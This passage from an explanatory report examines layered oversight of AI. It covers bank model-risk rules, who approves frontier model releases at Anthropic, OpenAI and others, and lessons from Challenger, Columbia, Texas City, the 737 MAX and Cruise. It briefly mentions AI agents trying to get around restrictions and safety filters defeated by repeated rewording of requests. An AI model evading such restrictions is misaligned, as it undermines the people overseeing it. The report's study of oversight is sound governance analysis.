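Banks have also governed mathematical models, such as those that predict which borrowers will default, for longer than most companies have. Since May 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority has expected the boards of the larger banks that calculate their capital needs with their own models to decide how much model risk to accept. It also expects these banks to name a senior manager who is responsible for model risk and for carrying out the board's decision.

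American regulators rely less on named individuals and more on how well reviewers challenge a model. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that introduced "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. According to the guidance, this depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer falls short if their bonus depends on the launch, they cannot read the code, or their reports go unanswered. An organisation chart shows none of this, so effective challenge is a useful test of any oversight function, including those under the EU code and the Accord.

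Revised guidance replaced the 2011 text in April 2026. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. It therefore covers an American bank's statistical model for scoring loan applications but not an agent that reads the applications and decides what to do next, even though the agent's behaviour is harder to predict. The bank still has a general duty to operate safely, and it is free to apply the same tests to its agents.

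Singapore's central bank chose a broader scope in its draft guidelines of November 2025, which covered generative AI and agents along with older kinds of AI. Under the draft, institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and grade each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Institutions with significant exposure would also set up a committee drawn from several departments. Breaking such guidelines is not an offence in Singapore, but the central bank considers compliance when it assesses an institution's risk, so a bank has more reason to follow them than to follow a framework that no supervisor checks.

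## Who decides whether a frontier AI model is released?

The EU code lets each developer choose who approves a release, and developers' policies differ. An invented example helps compare them. A developer has finished a model that is far more capable than its last one. Tests suggest that it could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon, though a filter blocks nearly all requests for such help. The sales team has promised customers the model by the end of the month, but the safety staff want six more weeks to test the filter.

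### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic would handle this case under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks first published in 2023. Under version 3.4 (2026), in effect since July 8, the company's experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. The report covers what the models can do, how the company protects against misuse, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and the company usually asks outside experts for comments too.

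The report and comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of Anthropic's directors.

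In the invented case, the safety staff would have to convince the chief executive and the scaling officer. The directors would read the staff's objections later, and customers might already be using the model by then, because the policy sets no waiting period between the decision and the release. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two decision-makers. The scaling officer can probably block a release, because the officer's listed duties include approving such decisions. But the officer is an employee, and the policy does not prevent a chief executive from appointing a replacement who is more likely to agree.

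The reporting schedule creates another gap. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each release. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. But the policy sets out the sequence of drafting, criticism, approval and notice to the board only for Risk Reports. The main internal check on a release between reports is the scaling officer's general duty to approve decisions.

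*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus describes a further check before every release. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team analyses whether the model could help cyberattackers, and the company may respond by delaying the release, restricting access or withholding the model from general use.

### When the board and the trust must approve

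Anthropic's board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the danger that one company's models add to the danger other developers' models already pose. For example, if two rivals already sell models that give as much help with biological weapons as Anthropic's new model, its executives might admit that the model is dangerous but argue that releasing it would change little because an attacker could already use a rival's. The Risk Report would then have to compare the company's models and protections with its competitors', and describe what the company had done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

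This argument deserves extra scrutiny because every developer can make it at the same time. If three companies each cite the other two to justify a release, all three release their models and together create the risk that each called unavoidable.

Earlier versions of the policy made a firmer promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, reasoning that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

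Anthropic still promises to delay in narrower circumstances. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers that appropriate. Its executives therefore have as much discretion as before, but staff who want a delay no longer have a fixed rule to cite.

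The board's vote depends on whether marginal risk plays a major role in a particular case, but the policy doesn't say who decides this. It makes the scaling officer responsible for interpreting the policy, so the officer may end up deciding whether the board and the trust vote on the officer's own decision. Sharma advises investors to ask who ensures that the company obtains the required approvals. Someone who did not take part in the original decision, such as the chair of a board committee, would be a better choice than the officer.

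The chief executive and scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust's right to approve some Risk Reports therefore depends on a document that the board can amend without the trust's consent. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the rewrite, concludes that the arrangement depends on trusting Anthropic, because the company can change the policy at any time. But Mowshowitz also says that the most important commitments include the points at which executives, the board and the trust can veto a major advance.

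### What can staff report?

Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the scaling officer or to at least one executive who does not answer to that officer. The company must investigate, document its findings and protect the person who reported. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. The full Risk Report also goes to at least 200 employees, who could notice if the published version left out something important.

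If a report concerns the scaling officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no equivalent rule for reports about the chief executive, even though an executive who receives one may well work for the person accused.

The channel is also limited to breaches of the policy. If the chief executive and scaling officer read the safety staff's objections, followed every step and released the model anyway, they would have complied with the policy, even if their judgement was poor. The staff could raise the matter with directors informally, but the policy would not require anyone to reconsider.

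### The trust and the founders' share

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, and Anthropic designed it so that the trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October prospectus for its initial public offering, explains how the trust elects and removes a majority of directors through a special class of stock. According to Anthropic's announcement, trust-appointed directors became a majority of the board in April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

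Anthropic's seven co-founders hold another special share through a company they own together. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and that the founders control the election of the other three. The company's shares began trading on November 19, but public shareholders cannot outvote the founders' share while it exists.

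The founders vote this share as a group. If most of them cannot agree, it follows the split among ordinary voting shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's special share has no expiry date.

Neither the trust nor the founders' share gives anyone a simple way to halt a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management and strategy under the prospectus. To stop the model in the invented case, the trustees could withhold approval if the company's argument relied on marginal risk. Otherwise they would have to either persuade the directors to intervene or replace some of them, which could take longer than the release.

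Since April, the trustees have also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, but the policy does not require the company to wait for the comments before releasing a model.

The directors could order the chief executive to wait, and the four appointed by the trust would form a majority. The board also has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee model safety and security, but Sharma does not say that it can stop a release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had not seen any explicit rule that management must defer to the board on such decisions. A board can normally overrule its chief executive without such a rule, but directors may lose time if they have to establish their authority during a dispute.

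The trustees' expertise also matters because they choose the directors who would have to intervene. In October, four of the five seats were filled, by the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. People with these backgrounds can judge whether executives have been candid, but they would probably need outside help to judge whether six more weeks of testing would make a filter safer. Frazier notes that the founders helped select the first trustees, which may protect the company's mission but raises doubts about the trust's independence.

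Shareholders can also limit the trust. When the company first described the trust, a sufficiently large majority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to grow over time, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Mowshowitz reads the 2026 prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Both groups work for the company the trust is supposed to restrain, so their agreement would be weak evidence that outsiders' interests were safe.

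An outside shareholder who thinks the company has ignored the trust agreement will find it difficult to sue. According to Sharma, an investor or group needs at least 10% of the votes attached to a defined set of shares, and must hold those shares for a year before suing and throughout the case. The trustees, the company and the founders' group can enforce the agreement separately.

### OpenAI's procedure

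At OpenAI, the safety staff would bring their case to the internal Safety Advisory Group, which assesses a model's risks and recommends protections. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. So far, this resembles Anthropic's procedure, since the executive can reject the group's advice.

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an explicit power to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. It can also require changes to safety procedures. OpenAI agreed to these powers in an October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, when it converted its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation. The foundation, a non-profit, owns 26% of that corporation and can appoint and remove all of its directors.

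In the invented case, the committee could use that power to insist on the extra six weeks even if Altman decided that the filter was good enough. It would not have to prove that he had broken a rule. OpenAI would find it harder to withdraw the power than to rewrite an internal policy, because it made the commitment to a state official. But the committee can use the power only if it hears about a dispute before the release.

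Its members also have to be willing to use their authority. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, so the same people may have to approve a business plan and later halt the model it depends on. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the memorandum offers stronger protection than earlier proposals, but that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

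OpenAI has kept its foundation's board and its commercial board partly separate. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer. Both can therefore follow the business without voting on its commercial plans. But even a board with clear legal powers can find them hard to use. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, and he returned within days.

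### Other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have also published safety frameworks. Their 2025 versions gave less detail than Anthropic's and OpenAI's about who can overrule whom, and the companies may have since reassigned these decisions.

Google DeepMind's framework required staff to write a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, once a model reached a critical level of capability. An internal governance body had to find the safety case adequate before general release. In the invented example, the safety staff would have to convince a group instead of a single executive. A group can bring in more kinds of expertise, but outsiders may find it harder to tell who was responsible for a bad decision.

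Under Microsoft's framework, the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, decided whether to release a model. Staff had to send them the test results and a recommendation, and argue that the protections had reduced the risk to an acceptable level and that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. The framework also referred to the company's general board oversight and internal audit, but did not require the board to vote on each model.

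Meta's framework left the decision to senior leaders, who drew on reviews by internal and sometimes external experts. If they rated a model high-risk, the company would not release it until protections had lowered the risk. Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and controlling shareholder, so Meta's directors have little independent power to enforce such a rule.

xAI's framework relied more on numbers. One condition for deployment was that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. A numerical limit gives safety staff a clear reason to refuse a release, but it only works if the test resembles real attacks. A filter could pass it and still fail against someone patient enough to keep rewording the request. The framework assigned owners to particular risks but did not set out a chain of approval for releases.

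| Company | Who assesses and recommends | Who decides | Who is told | Who can halt or reverse a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts, usually with outside comments | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with approval from the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Board and trust, after the decision | Board, through its general authority; trust indirectly, by replacing directors |
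| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee, as part of its oversight | Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Internal teams, through a safety case | Internal governance body | Governments, in some cases of serious unresolved risk | No separate body named |
| Meta (2025) | Internal reviewers, sometimes with outside experts | Senior leaders | Not specified | No separate body named |
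| Microsoft (2025) | Internal assessors | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Not specified for each release | No separate body named, beyond general board oversight |
| xAI (2025) | Staff who test models against set limits | Not specified | Not specified for each release | No separate body named |

### Should executives make the decision?

Executives have a good claim to decide because they can get the relevant knowledge quickly. If a question comes up about a filter, a chief executive can get an answer the same afternoon from the engineers who tested it, while most directors would have to rely on a summary. Anthropic's experience supports this. In October 2024, it dropped a requirement to test models with methods fixed in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical.

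The need for speed is a stronger reason to let executives stop a release than to let them approve one. If outsiders defeat the filter, someone must be able to withdraw the model within hours, even on a weekend. But a new model can usually wait a few days while a committee reads the objections. A company could therefore let any of several people halt a release but require more agreement to start one.

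Accountability is the best reason to keep the board out of routine approvals. If directors approve every model, they have to judge their own decision when a model causes harm. The board can instead review a named executive's decision afterwards and dismiss that executive. Anthropic's arrangement weakens accountability slightly by naming two people, since each could blame the other. OpenAI's lets the chief executive delegate, so the company needs to record who made each decision.

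The main objection is that the executives who decide are also responsible for sales and fundraising. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If holding back a new model reduced revenue by a tenth, a six-week delay would cost about $770 million. Anthropic could afford that, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, but it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. An executive who has to find the money for those commitments has a strong incentive to believe that the filter is good enough.

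Corporate law gives these executives some room to resist the pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which must balance shareholders' interests with those of the people they affect and a stated public purpose. Their directors could defend a costly delay more easily than directors of an ordinary company. But ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) cites experts who think Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. An executive could also defend an early release by pointing to the patients or scientists the model might help.

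Telling the board about a release afterwards is adequate only if the board can still undo it. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recover weapons instructions that a user has already copied. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it cannot recall the model, so directors who learn of the release a day late can punish the executive but can't prevent the harm.

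Developers could leave release decisions to executives and still give directors time to act. For models above a set level of danger, the chief executive could send the decision and the staff's objections to a board committee a week before release. If the committee did nothing, the release would go ahead. Assuming a delay costs a tenth of revenue, that week would cost Anthropic about $128 million. The company could avoid much of that cost by waiting until the committee had seen the results before promising customers a date.

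Sharma proposes that anyone who overrides a pause should have to record their name and reasons before the release, and that the chief financial officer should work out what a 90-day delay would cost before anyone approves the launch. At the same assumed rate, that delay would cost Anthropic about $1.6 billion. A board that knew the figure in advance could keep enough cash to cover it, and could adjust sales targets and executives' bonuses so that nobody lost pay for recommending a delay.

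## What have accidents in other industries shown about layered oversight?

Safety staff at an AI developer who ask for six more weeks of testing are in much the same position as engineers who want to postpone a rocket launch. Spaceflight, oil refining and aviation have had several layers of oversight for decades. After major accidents, investigators have questioned people at every level about what they knew and what they could have done. Two models of how accidents happen make the findings easier to compare.

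### How layers lose control

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes a chain of levels that runs from government through regulators, companies, managers and staff to the work itself. Laws become regulations, then company policies, then plans, and each level adds details that the level above could not know. Work reports, incident reports and reviews carry information back up. Each level can control the one below only as well as its information allows, so a board that receives misleading reports has little control, even if it has full authority.

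Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who studied industrial hazards, also explains why safe practices decay. Rules always leave people some freedom in how they do a job. Managers push to cut costs and workers look for ways to save effort, and both tend to move the work closer to the point where it becomes dangerous. People may not notice, because hazardous systems usually have several protections and weakening one has no visible effect.

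Suppose the retailer's supervisors cut their reviews of large refunds from three minutes to one, the finance department cancels the daily check of 50 small refunds, and the engineers stop testing minor updates to the agent. Each change saves money, and for months nothing goes wrong. Then an update makes the agent misread the returns policy, and little remains to catch the error. Rasmussen found a similar pattern in the capsizing of a ferry off Zeebrugge in 1987, which killed 193 people. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable, and each had tried to save money without seeing how the decisions combined.

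Rasmussen expected safety campaigns to work only while managers kept them up, and wider safety margins to shrink under the same pressures. He thought it more promising to show people where the danger begins and let them learn to work near it. Planting errors in refund reviews does this, because supervisors can see their catch rate fall before losses mount.

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, a 2004 paper by the MIT engineer Leveson, develops these ideas by treating accidents as failures of control between levels. Anyone who controls something, whether a pilot or a board, needs a goal, the power to act, an accurate idea of how the system works, and a way to find out what it is doing. If one of these is missing, an accident can happen even though every part works as specified. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander because its software treated sensor noise as a sign that the craft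 had landed. Similarly, the refund agent can lose a large sum without exceeding its $200 limit.

Feedback can also measure the wrong thing. Leveson describes control rooms where an indicator showed only that a valve had power, but operators thought it showed that the valve had moved. A dashboard that counts approved refunds misleads directors in the same way if they assume that someone examined each refund.

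### Challenger: the objection that stopped halfway up

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, learned that the temperature at the next morning's launch would be about 26°F. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been 53°F, and hot gas had leaked past some of them. The engineers feared that colder rubber would seal too slowly, and Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53°F.

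Officials at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, challenged this advice in a teleconference, and one said he was "appalled". Thiokol's staff left the call to confer for about half an hour. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch until they realised nobody was listening. A senior manager then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the company's recommendation. The next day, Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

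The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. The burden of proof had also been reversed. NASA normally expected Thiokol to show that the boosters were ready, but that night the engineers felt they had to prove that the seals would fail. They couldn't, because they had little data from such low temperatures. Lund told the commission that he took several days to realise the roles had switched.

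Marshall's manager of shuttle projects decided not to refer the dispute upwards, and told Marshall's director the next morning that the two sides had resolved it. The shuttle programme manager, the launch director and the head of space flight at NASA headquarters had more authority over the launch, but none of them knew that Thiokol's engineers had objected. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known.

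The senior managers had also missed earlier warnings. After a seal was seriously damaged in 1985, Marshall formally restricted further launches, then waived the restriction six times in a row without telling them. According to the Presidential Commission, NASA and Thiokol managers first failed to recognise the problem with the joint, then failed to fix it, then treated it as an acceptable risk. Each successful flight made the next waiver easier to justify, much as Rasmussen's model would predict.

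NASA's safety staff could have challenged the waivers, but they had little independence or time. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had invited them to the teleconference. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and related work, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. From 1983, Marshall no longer had to report most safety problems to the programme manager.

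NASA's records contained evidence of the seal problem before the Challenger accident. The boosters' main joints had only one seal problem during the first nine flights, but more than half of the later flights had one. Marshall's head of reliability and quality said after the accident that the data "just jumps off the page", but nobody had put the figures together beforehand.

### Columbia: safety staff in the room

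Seventeen years later, NASA's safety staff attended the important meetings but rarely challenged anyone. On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia 82 seconds after launch. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, and NASA staff made three separate requests for images that might show the damage, but managers did not obtain any. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

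The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains why the requests failed. The engineers knew the foam strike was larger than any they had seen, but could not tell how much damage it had done. Managers could have asked for images but did not, because foam had hit earlier shuttles without causing a disaster and an expert they trusted told them any damage would only need repair after landing. They asked who wanted the images, but not whether the images would be useful.

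The engineers had sent one request through their own department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers took it as a technical preference rather than an urgent need. The engineers never learned that the managers had not meant their decision to be final. NASA's rules required the mission's managers to meet every day, but they met only five times in 16 days. Safety staff attended the discussions but did not question the analysis, and the most senior safety official consulted at headquarters deferred to the programme's managers.

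As before Challenger's launch, the engineers had to prove there was a danger, but this time managers had also turned down the images that might have proved it. Those images could have led to a rescue. NASA later calculated that by working around the clock it could have had another shuttle, Atlantis, ready by February 10, leaving five days to reach Columbia before its crew could no longer remove carbon dioxide from the air. The rescue would have needed a nearly flawless launch and exposed four more astronauts to the same risk from foam.

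The investigators recommended an independent technical authority with the sole power to grant exceptions to the shuttle's technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. According to the recommendation published by Spaceflight Now, NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, so the shuttle programme could not cut its budget. Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, explained in a FlightGlobal report by Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

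Under such an arrangement, Marshall could not have waived its own launch constraint six times. But the authority would still have needed accurate reports, and it might have made the same mistake if its experts had shared the managers' beliefs about foam.

### Texas City: the reassuring number

At BP's refinery in Texas City, the danger grew over years without causing a dispute that anyone could escalate. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting part of the plant pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. At one point the instruments showed about 8 feet of liquid when the actual level was 158 feet. The tower overflowed, liquid escaped through an old vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All the dead were in or near temporary office trailers that BP had placed close to the stack.

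The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, also found that BP's leaders relied mainly on a misleading measure of safety, the personal injury rate, which was very low at Texas City. Most such injuries come from falls and other simple accidents, so the rate can improve while pipes corrode and alarms stop working. BP also used the rate to set bonuses, which gave managers a financial reason to concentrate on it.

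The plant's records contained better warnings. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the tower's gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups, but operators had not reported these events and managers had not reviewed the computer records. There had also been eight dangerous releases from the vent system, but the company had investigated only two as safety incidents. Some staff feared that managers would punish them for reporting problems.

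From 2002, the refinery's managers and BP's senior management received repeated warnings about ageing equipment and the effects of budget cuts. They had the authority to pay for repairs, but BP executives told the refinery to cut its 2005 capital budget by 25%. The board had the least information, because reports to directors omitted three major accidents at the refinery. No director was responsible for checking how well BP prevented such accidents.

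The CSB's chair, Carolyn Merritt, said that BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" safety audits and risk information, according to Claims Journal (2007). Better reports help directors who have not heard about a problem, but those who knew and did not act may need more expertise or a stronger reason to act. In *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, the agency asked BP both to improve its incident reporting and to appoint a director with expertise in preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases.

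The federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, had also been concentrating on sites with high injury rates. According to CBS News, it had inspected the refinery's systems for preventing major accidents only once, in 1998. An additional layer of oversight protects less if it relies on the same misleading figure as the layer below. By the accident's twentieth anniversary, 25 of the investigators' 26 recommendations had been closed, and the one still open was addressed to OSHA, according to the CSB.

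An AI developer's board could make a similar mistake by relying on user complaints. Complaints might fall because the model had become more polite, even as it became more capable of helping someone make a weapon. The CSB recommends tracking whether safety work happens on time, as well as counting near misses. A developer could likewise count overdue safety tests and agents' attempts to get around restrictions.

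### Boeing 737 MAX: checking an employer's work

Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings activated it repeatedly in October 2018 and March 2019. The two resulting crashes killed 346 people.

A committee of the US House of Representatives investigated the crashes and reported in 2020 that Boeing had received an early warning. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the software and described the outcome as catastrophic. Boeing did not give this result to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the aircraft. It also left the software out of the pilots' manuals, so before the first crash most pilots did not know it existed.

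The FAA relies on some of a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. They understand the design better than most outsiders, but they may have to delay a product made by the company that pays them and controls their careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did this work, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

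After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the worldwide fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had the authority to ground the aircraft, but it let them keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The short-term risk seemed acceptable because the agency had warned pilots and expected the fix within months, but the second crash happened before the fix was ready.

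Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety until after the second 737 MAX crash, a gap that a Delaware court later cited when it let shareholders sue the directors. The board also had no regular process that required managers to report on safety. Directors could have demanded information at any time, but they depended on executives to tell them when something needed their attention.

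Regulators of frontier AI also depend on developers, who run many of the tests on their own models and describe the results. If a developer's employees do this work, the regulator needs a way to hear from them without going through their managers.

### Cruise: what the regulators heard

The case closest to an autonomous AI agent involves Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors controlled. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. The car's software mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over. Pulling over is often a safe response to a collision, but the pedestrian was under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

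The Cruise employees who met officials the next day knew about the dragging. They planned to play the full video without commentary, but poor internet connections interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its statements to reporters. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road, suspended the company's permits on October 24 and accused it of misrepresenting safety information.

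In a January 2024 report, Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise had hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, poor coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It found that leaders had been preoccupied with correcting reports that blamed their car for the first impact, but it did not find that they had set out to deceive anyone. That conclusion deserves some caution because Cruise commissioned the review. In November 2024, the company admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

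In the NASA cases, managers stopped a concern before it reached people with more authority. Cruise's leaders already knew what the car had done, but the company failed to give its regulators a full account. A company can make this failure less likely by sending regulators a written account of everything the system did, including after the first fault, and naming the person who checked the account against the logs.

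### How far do these lessons apply to AI agents?

All five cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often similar organisations avoid one. Investigators also knew which warnings had mattered, whereas managers at the time had heard many concerns that came to nothing. Still, two inquiries 17 years apart found that NASA's engineers had been trying to prove that a flight was unsafe, which suggests that reorganising an agency doesn't necessarily change who managers expect to provide proof.

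The hazards of AI agents are less well known than those of rockets or refineries. Thiokol's engineers could name the part that worried them and the lowest temperature for which they had flight data, but an AI developer may not discover what a model can do until customers start using it. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, points out that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and that their assumptions about accidents no longer cover every cause in computer-intensive systems. Copying a refinery's checklist would therefore help an AI company less than asking which outcomes it must prevent, who can prevent them, and how those people will learn that a control has failed.

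AI also changes faster. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) notes that a new model can make earlier risk calculations obsolete within months, and suggests learning from finance instead of slow-moving industries such as nuclear power. Its recommendations include giving each type of risk an owner and having the owners meet regularly. When rules and feedback are slow, Leveson proposes moving some control to lower levels, where people see problems sooner. That is a reason to let supervisors stop an AI agent without waiting for a new policy.

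AI Frontiers identifies two other differences. Many AI risks involve an adversary, unlike the failure of an O-ring. A fraudster, for example, will keep rewording a request until the refund agent pays. The harm can also fall mostly on people outside the company. BP's explosion caused over $1.5 billion in financial losses, so the company had strong reasons to prevent another. A developer whose model helped a terrorist might bear only a small part of the losses, so its board would have less financial reason to act on a warning.

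Professional licensing is weaker in AI too. Airlines need licensed pilots, and a pilot who refuses an unsafe flight can cite rules that also bind the airline. Nobody needs a licence to build or deploy a refund agent. But the difference is smaller for engineers, since most US states do not require those employed by manufacturers to have a licence. Thiokol's and Boeing's engineers probably had much the same protection as an AI company's safety staff, who rely mainly on their employer's rules and whistleblower laws.

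AI agents have one clear advantage, because software can record each action they take. After a bad refund, the retailer could see which records the agent had opened and run a corrected version on the same complaint, whereas NASA could not repeat a launch. But organisations have to choose to keep these logs, and most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed did not report doing so. Someone also has to read the logs. NASA had the figures on seal damage and BP's computers had years of data on dangerous start-ups, but both still had accidents. The retailer could ask a member of its risk staff to search the agent's logs each week for patterns that no single refund would reveal. That person could report them to someone who can stop the agent and does not answer to the head of customer service.

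## What happens when the layers disagree?

Suppose the employee who searches the retailer's logs reports that the refund agent is making more mistakes, and the head of customer service disagrees. The best way to settle the dispute depends on what it is about.

The layers may disagree about facts, which more evidence can settle. The risk employee thinks that 4% of large refunds are mistaken, while the head of customer service thinks the rate is still 2%. A careful check of 500 recent large refunds should find about 20 mistakes if the risk employee is right and about 10 if the head of customer service is right. At three minutes per refund, the check would take 25 hours.

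Two layers may agree on the figures but not on whether the agent has crossed a threshold. The retailer's rule halts large payouts when the total reaches $40,000 in an hour. If the agent has paid $38,000 and approved another $5,000 that has not left the bank, both layers can claim to be following the rule. The retailer needs to name someone in advance to interpret it, preferably someone whose targets don't depend on the agent. The agent should stay paused until that person answers, because delaying refunds by an hour does little harm.

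The head of customer service might instead accept that the agent has crossed the limit, but argue that $40,000 is too low for December. That argument should go to the council that set the limit, with estimates of the losses and delays under a higher limit. The current limit should apply until the council decides, because otherwise anyone who breached a limit could avoid it by disputing it.

Finally, the layers may disagree about who has the authority to decide. The head of customer service may claim the sole right to suspend the service, while the head of security claims the right to cut off any agent's credentials. The board or chief executive has to settle this, ideally before anything goes wrong, because studying refunds can't resolve it.

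People can easily confuse a dispute about the facts with one about the risk threshold or about who decides. At the AI developer whose safety staff want six more weeks to test a filter, more tests would help if the executives doubt that anyone can get past it. If the executives already accept that a patient attacker could, and want to release the model anyway, the tests would delay the release by six weeks without resolving the dispute. Asking each side which result would change its mind is a quick way to tell these disputes apart. If either side can't name one, the dispute is probably about the threshold or about who decides.

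### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses a model to show that the person with the right to decide (formal authority) may lack effective control (real authority). A board can reverse almost anything its chief executive does. But the chief executive has real authority if the directors know much less and think their aims are similar to the chief executive's, because they will then usually approve the chief executive's proposal rather than risk making a worse choice themselves.

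Some invented figures for their model show how large the gap can be. Suppose directors learn enough to judge for themselves in 10% of cases, and executives do in 90%. Directors choose when they are informed, and otherwise approve what informed executives recommend. The directors then decide 10% of cases and the executives effectively decide 81% (0.9 × 0.9). In the other 9%, nobody knows enough to act. If the executives and the board prefer the same option 70% of the time, the board approves an option it would not have chosen in about 24% of all cases (0.81 × 0.3).

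Directors lose more control when they have too many decisions to make or too little time for each. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it. An executive puts directors in a similar position by promising customers a release date before the board has seen the test results.

In the model, closer supervision also leads executives to put less effort into finding good proposals, because they expect the board to overrule them. This is a reason for directors to leave most product decisions to executives, but a weaker reason to do so for the few releases that could do serious harm.

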